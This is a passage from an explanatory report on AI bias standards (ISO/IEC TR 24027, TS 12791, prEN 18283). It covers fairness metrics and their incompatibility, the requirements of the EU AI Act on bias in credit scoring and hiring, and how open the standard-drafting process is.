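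Allowing a delta eases the conflict only a little. When p is 80% for one group and 70% for the other, keeping the parity gap to at most 1 point requires TPR and FPR to be within 10 points of each other. If the lender also lets the TPRs and FPRs differ between groups by 1 point, the limit rises to 20 points. Even the model in Example 2, which is not very accurate, has a TPR 56 points above its FPR for immigrants and 76 points above for non-immigrants. Example 1 avoids the conflict because 90% of both groups are creditworthy.

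*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) reviews this result, and Clause 7 cites a later version of that paper as a source on metrics. But the clause does not state that its four metrics can be incompatible, so readers could easily conclude that a careful developer should try to satisfy them all.

The report does cite a better-known impossibility result, by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. The citation is in Clause 5, in support of the point that reducing one kind of bias can increase another. Their theorem concerns scores, and it does not involve demographic parity. It covers three conditions:

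- *calibration within groups*: among people with a score of 75%, three quarters are creditworthy in each group;
- *balance for the positive class*: creditworthy people have the same average score in each group;
- *balance for the negative class*: uncreditworthy people have the same average score in each group.

A short calculation shows why these conflict. Let y be the average score of creditworthy people and x the average score of everyone else. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to p, so p = y × p + x × (1 − p), or

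x × (1 − p) = (1 − y) × p.

If p differs between the groups, this can hold for both only if x = 0 and y = 1, so the model must predict perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version, so a small delta does not remove the conflict.

This conflict was behind a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who were not rearrested, the tool had rated black defendants as high-risk twice as often as white ones. The developer, Northpointe, replied that among defendants rated high-risk, about the same proportion of each group went on to be rearrested. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* explains that both were right about the numbers. Because rearrest rates differed between the groups and the predictions were imperfect, the tool could not have met both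 sides' standards of fairness.

### What Clause 7 leaves out

Clause 7 has no test for calibration or equal precision, the kind of fairness Northpointe relied on in the COMPAS dispute. This is surprising because the dispute was well known by 2021.

The report also omits *individual fairness*, the idea that similar people should get similar results. Formally, the difference between two people's decisions must be no greater than the distance between the two people on some measure of similarity. Group averages can match even when two applicants with nearly identical files get opposite answers. It is hard to agree on a measure of similarity, which may be why the drafters left individual fairness out. But Clause 8 lists a technique for detecting and removing individual bias, and the report has no matching metric.

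The report also omits causal metrics such as *counterfactual fairness*, which requires that the decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group. Researchers disagree about what this means. Changing the name on a résumé is a fairly clear idea, but changing an applicant's race and everything that followed from it is much less clear.

For regression, where a system predicts a quantity such as a suitable credit limit, Clause 7 gives no formulas but refers readers to two papers. It does not cover generated text. The four formulas apply to such text only after someone has sorted it into categories. Meding notes that some researchers use the classical metrics when language models perform classification tasks, but that these models usually have no single predefined use.

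The clause names two alternatives, minimax fairness and Pareto fairness, without defining them. They address a serious weakness of the other four metrics, which a developer can satisfy by making things worse for the better-off group. In Example 2, the lender could achieve equality of opportunity by refusing eight more creditworthy non-immigrants. The TPR for non-immigrants would fall to 57/70, or 81%, with no benefit to immigrants. Minimax fairness means making the error rate of the worst-served group as low as possible. Pareto fairness rules out a model if another one would serve some group better and no group worse.

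### Choosing a metric and a delta

ISO/IEC call finding the right metrics for a given context "the main challenge", but give no rule for choosing them. The best defence of this omission is that no general rule would work. In a hospital, missing a case of sepsis is usually worse than a false alarm, so *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical models, prioritises equal rates of missed cases. A court may worry more about detaining people who would not have reoffended. Barr and colleagues also defend the report by arguing that a single publication can't cover everything and has to point readers to the research.

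This justifies not prescribing one metric, but the drafters could still have given some guidance. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018), which they cite, offers some. Early users of the Aequitas auditing tool complained that they could not connect its many metrics to their problems, so the team drew up a "fairness tree" with policymakers. One question in the tree is whether the system's decisions will help people or hurt them. The main concern is people the system wrongly leaves out if its decisions help, and people it wrongly selects if they hurt.

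The choice of metric also depends on capacity. One US city could offer support to only 150 of about 400,000 people with repeated contact with the justice system. Saleiro and colleagues compared the share of people whom the model did not select who went on to reoffend, and found 6% among 18- to 25-year-olds and 3% among 36- to 55-year-olds. They did not compare the share of people in need whom the model missed, because with so few places any model would miss nearly all of them. TR 24027 could have included a page of advice like this without requiring a particular metric.

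Annex A uses deltas of 2 points and 1 point without explanation. It also measures gaps by subtraction, whereas Aequitas divides one group's rate by the other's. Under the common "80% rule", the ratio has to be between 0.8 and 1.25. The rejected first model in Example 1 accepts 80% of immigrants and 90% of non-immigrants, a ratio of 0.89, so it would pass. If the lender compared refusals instead, the ratio would be 2 and the same model would fail. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also warns that this seemingly harmless choice can affect the result.

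Recent research has paid more attention to who should choose fairness metrics. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) had 26 people without AI expertise assess a credit-rating model. None chose demographic parity, the one metric that both of the report's examples use. Their most frequent choice was counterfactual fairness, which Clause 7 omits, and 20 of the 26 used different metrics for different characteristics. For the most common combinations of metric and characteristic, their average tolerance was between about 3% and 6%, whereas experts often allow 10% or 20%. The study is small and nine participants found the metrics hard work, so it is weak evidence about public opinion. But it suggests that consulting affected people, as Clause 8 recommends, could change which test a lender uses.

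Other researchers try to make the reasons for choosing a metric explicit. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) identifies the moral assumptions behind group metrics so that an auditor can check whether they suit the case. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) weights several metrics to reflect the priorities of different stakeholders. Weighting helps people negotiate, but incompatible metrics still can't all be satisfied at once.

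Fixing the metric and delta in advance, as Clause 7 suggests, stops a company from choosing them to fit its results, but the company can still choose an easy test. The lender in Example 2 follows the procedure and can call its model unbiased while refusing 15 of 80 creditworthy immigrants. Clause 8's partial remedy is to set absolute limits on errors as well as limits on the gaps between groups. If the lender had set a limit of 10% on refusals of creditworthy applicants in any group, the model would have failed.

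## How the report fed into binding requirements and EU standards

The advice in ISO/IEC TR 24027 is optional, so a lender, for example, can ignore all of it. When the report came out, no international standard set out the steps for treating unwanted bias. In February 2022, SC 42 started work on a document to fill this gap, and ISO/IEC published it on 31 October 2024 as technical specification TS 12791. The proposal limited the specification to classification and regression because most of the experts' contributions to TR 24027 had been about those tasks.

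TS 12791 takes its types of bias from TR 24027 and adds requirements. No law obliges a company to adopt it, but a company that claims to follow it, or agrees to in a contract, must meet those requirements.

### From advice to requirements

The right-hand column of the table follows the final draft of TS 12791, on which national bodies voted between June and September 2024.

| Subject | Advice in TR 24027 | Requirement in TS 12791 |
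|---|---|---|
| People affected | Work out at the start whom the system will affect | Identify stakeholders throughout development |
| Buying a system or data | Add terms on bias to contracts | Suppliers disclose what could affect bias, or justify withholding it |
| Acceptable results | Set limits before testing | Set, justify and document tolerances before evaluation, with numbers for any criteria about outputs |
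| Testing | Test accuracy separately for each group | Test the data for each at-risk group, then the model and the whole system |
| After release | Keep monitoring | Keep logs and set criteria for repeating the tests |

An *at-risk group* is a subset of stakeholders that unwanted bias can adversely affect. Stakeholders include people who never use the system. For example, ISO/IEC count the players of real chess matches as stakeholders in an online chess program that learned from their games.

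The procurement rules matter most to a company that buys its model. A bank's supplier has to provide information about matters such as the choice of algorithm and unrepresentative samples. Data sellers have to explain where the data came from and how often the labellers agreed with each other. A supplier that is legally barred from disclosing something has to say so and state how much it is withholding. Disclosing the labellers' working conditions is only recommended, although the drafters note that these conditions can affect the labels.

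The rules on acceptance criteria would have affected the second lender in Annex A of TR 24027, whose model passed a test of demographic parity but was 10 percentage points less accurate for immigrants. TS 12791 requires a company to tell the relevant stakeholders about such a difference and explain it, and to compare how correct the results are for each group. Demographic parity does not measure correctness, so the lender probably could not have used it as its only metric.

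TS 12791 sets no threshold, so the lender could still set a tolerance of 10 percentage points, write down its reasons and pass. The specification refers readers back to Clause 7 of TR 24027 for metrics, with all that clause's gaps. The lender also has to name the stakeholders who took part in the decision, and they have to indicate whether they are satisfied with the system, but the draft attaches no consequence if they are not.

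### Keeping gender out of the model but in the test

ISO/IEC give the example of a credit-rating company that removes gender from its training data, along with first names and other features that could reveal it. The company can still test for gender bias by collecting each person's gender as *metadata*, information attached to a record but not given to the model. The tester then compares the model's results for men and women.

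TR 24027 suggested restoring demographic data for the test. TS 12791 requires this when checking the training data, but only "if the group is identifiable from the available data". The requirement therefore does not apply to a company that has never collected data on ethnicity and cannot infer it. The company must still consider at-risk groups whose members the data do not identify, but this is a much weaker requirement than measuring how the system treats them.

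The data checks cover how many people from each group are in the dataset, whether missing or corrupted entries are spread evenly between groups, and whether the records contain the same amount of information for each group. For example, a lender might have equal numbers of immigrants and non-immigrants in its data but much shorter credit histories for the immigrants.

After a system is released, TS 12791 requires the company to decide when it will repeat its tests and to stick to that decision. It only recommends re-evaluation after an outside change, such as a move to a new country or a shift in social norms, unless the company's own criteria require it. For example, a lender whose criteria list a new market as a reason to retest must retest when it enters one.

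The list of remedies is as broad as the one in TR 24027 and gives little more help in choosing between them. One entry in the final draft also misleadingly states that "increasing decision thresholds tends to allow more people" to receive a positive outcome. If a bank scores applicants on their chance of repayment, a higher threshold means fewer loans. The statement is true only if the score measures risk and the bank accepts people below the threshold.

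### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include software that assesses creditworthiness or selects job applicants. Most of the duties fall on the *provider*, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses it, such as a bank.

Article 10 requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Providers must then take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

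Unlike TR 24027's notion of unwanted bias, this test does not depend on the system's objectives. An employer may want a résumé filter to reward continuous service, but if the data are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination against women, who take more career breaks, the provider has to act.

Article 10 does not specify a fairness metric or how much difference between groups is permitted. The legislators left such technical detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission sent its first request for these standards, M/593, to CEN and CENELEC in 2023, before the AI Act was final. It already asked for procedures to deal with bias in data and with discrimination through proxies. In 2025 the Commission replaced it with M/613, which ties the work to the articles of the finished law. According to the Commission, CEN and CENELEC must also report every six months, including on how they have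 involved small companies and groups representing society.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion and health. Gender is not one of them, so the credit-rating company in the example can hold gender data under the ordinary rules, but testing for ethnic bias is harder.

The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use special categories of data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, moved this permission from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a. It also extended the permission, where strictly necessary, to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk, but did not require these additional users to look for bias.

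The conditions are strict. A company has to:

- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- limit reuse and protect the data, for example by replacing names with codes;
- keep other parties from receiving or accessing the data;
- delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends;
- record why it needed them.

These conditions make it harder to follow TS 12791, whose final draft suggests independent audits and recommends keeping data, where appropriate, after a system's disposal so that past bias can be investigated. A company that tested its model with data on ethnicity may have to delete the data before anyone investigates, and it cannot simply hand them to an outside auditor. It could keep the test results and method, but an auditor could not recalculate the results from those alone.

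### Why the EU is writing its own standard

CEN and CENELEC already had two documents on bias. They had adopted TR 24027 in 2023, and they published their adoption of ISO/IEC TS 12791 on 12 November 2024. JTC 21 had worked with SC 42 on TS 12791, as ISO/IEC acknowledge in its foreword.

Neither text could serve as a harmonised standard. Davis and Schmidt point out in *Standardised bias?* that the adopted documents are not standards. Changing their status would not have been enough, because TS 12791 covers only classification and regression, whereas the AI Act also applies to high-risk systems that generate text or images. One sentence in the final draft recommends testing generative AI by switching the demographic group in a prompt and comparing the answers, but this is outside the document's stated scope. Both texts also rely on the concept of unwanted bias, which does not match the harms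 in Article 10.

JTC 21 is therefore writing prEN 18283. The German project page, DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), gives the start date as 5 November 2024, five days after ISO/IEC published TS 12791. The project belongs to JTC 21's engineering working group. A separate JTC 21 project covers the quality and governance of datasets.

prEN 18283 has a wider scope than TS 12791 because it covers AI systems in general. It also goes beyond Article 10's focus on data by including bias from "algorithmic factors, such as algorithm design choices", so it could cover a badly chosen decision threshold. The scope statement does not mention human cognitive bias, the third family of bias in TR 24027.

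The most debatable phrase in the scope is "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", because it again lets companies define a bias as wanted. A bank and its supplier could specify a model that favours applicants with long credit histories in the country, then argue that the effect on immigrants does not count as unwanted bias.

The phrase can be read less strictly, because the scope "includes" this kind of bias, which does not rule out others, and because the sentence ends with "in the context of the AI Act". JTC 21 may mean that companies must address biases the law prohibits as well as those they do not want. If so, JTC 21 should state this plainly in the standard, because a company looking for a loophole will prefer the narrower reading.

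### When the rules and standards take effect

DIN lists an English draft of prEN 18283 dated November 2026, which suggests that the standard has reached or is close to the public enquiry. During the enquiry, people and organisations in CEN and CENELEC's member countries can comment even if they do not belong to a national standards body, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). The drafters must then address the comments within a fixed time.

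After the enquiry, a draft normally goes to a formal vote. In October 2025, however, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025), they can now publish a draft without the formal vote if the enquiry vote is positive. They also asked JTC 21 to form small groups of already active experts to finish the drafts. This makes the enquiry more important for outsiders, who may not get another chance to influence the text.

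After publication, the Commission still has to assess the standard and cite it in the Official Journal. EN 18286, the first AI Act standard to be approved, supports Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation to 14 October. A lender's supplier that follows EN 18286 still has to show separately that its data meet Article 10.

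The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union postponed them, partly because the standards were late. The main dates are now:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and hiring;
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices;
- **2 August 2030** for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities.

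Other high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. A private lender could therefore keep using a biased credit model from 2026 without its supplier having to meet Article 10, although discrimination law would still apply.

JTC 21 has about a year to finish prEN 18283 before the first of these dates. EN 18286 went from adoption to citation in three months, so the schedule is feasible if the enquiry does not force a major rewrite. If the standard is late, providers will have to demonstrate compliance in another way. The Commission can also adopt "common specifications", its own technical rules, which give the same presumption of conformity.

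### Who should decide how much bias is acceptable?

Davis and Schmidt discuss the limits of standardisation under the headings of feasibility, legitimacy and fundamental rights. The choice of delta illustrates the problem of legitimacy. Engineers can measure the gap between two groups, but they cannot determine from their technical expertise whether a difference of 2 points is acceptable, and they were not elected to decide.

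A standards body can avoid this choice by specifying only the procedure, as SC 42 did in TS 12791. The company then sets its own limit and justifies it. This is hardly more democratic, because the company making the value judgement has a financial interest in a lenient limit. A standard with fixed limits would at least apply the same rule to everyone, though a limit that suits credit scoring might be wrong for medical diagnosis.

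Defenders of the system can reply that public authorities make the final decision. The European Commission checks whether a standard meets the requirements of the law before citing it, and the European Parliament or a member state can object afterwards. The Commission's *General FAQ* also explains that the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who can still try to show that an AI system does not comply. These checks work best against a standard that clearly contradicts the law and are less useful when the law gives no number and the committee has to choose one, because the Commission accepts that it may not interfere with technical content that is consistent with the law.

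### Do the metrics fit discrimination law?

Under EU law, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving it.

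A fairness metric can help show that a group is disadvantaged, but it cannot show whether the disadvantage is justified. Suppose two lenders both refuse 12% of women and 8% of men. The first uses income and existing debts, which predict repayment well. The second uses shopping habits, which add almost nothing to its predictions. The two score the same on demographic parity, but the second lender would have much more trouble defending itself in court.

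Some technical remedies for bias carry a legal risk. TR 24027 suggests separate decision thresholds for different groups, and TS 12791 lists separate classifiers. A man and a woman with the same score could then get different decisions because of their sex, which may be direct discrimination even if the remedy equalises the group averages. The report's loan examples also group people by immigration status, which is not itself a protected ground under the main EU equality directives, although they do cover grounds such as ethnic origin.

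The metrics are still useful. A lender that finds a gap of 4 points knows where to look for an explanation and can ask a lawyer whether that explanation is good enough. But companies may treat a passed test as proof that their system is legal. A harmonised standard could encourage this mistake, because following it creates a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. That presumption covers only the requirements of the Act that the standard addresses, so a rejected applicant can still sue under equality law.

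### Access to the drafting process

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about how the AI standards were being written. It argued that a few large companies dominated the work, and asked for experts' affiliations, consultants' clients, minutes and working documents to be published. It relied partly on the *James Elliott* judgment of 2016, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

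The European Commission replied that standardisation is a private activity, which it monitors but does not run. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The Commission had earlier told the campaigners that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. JTC 21 shares its minutes with participants, but the Commission cited data protection and copyright as reasons for not publishing them, according to the European Ombudsman.

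On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case, finding no maladministration because the Commission had taken concrete steps to oversee the process. The finding concerns only the Commission's conduct and does not oblige JTC 21 to publish anything. The public can comment on the draft of prEN 18283 during its enquiry but cannot look up who proposed the phrase "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" or what objections other experts raised.
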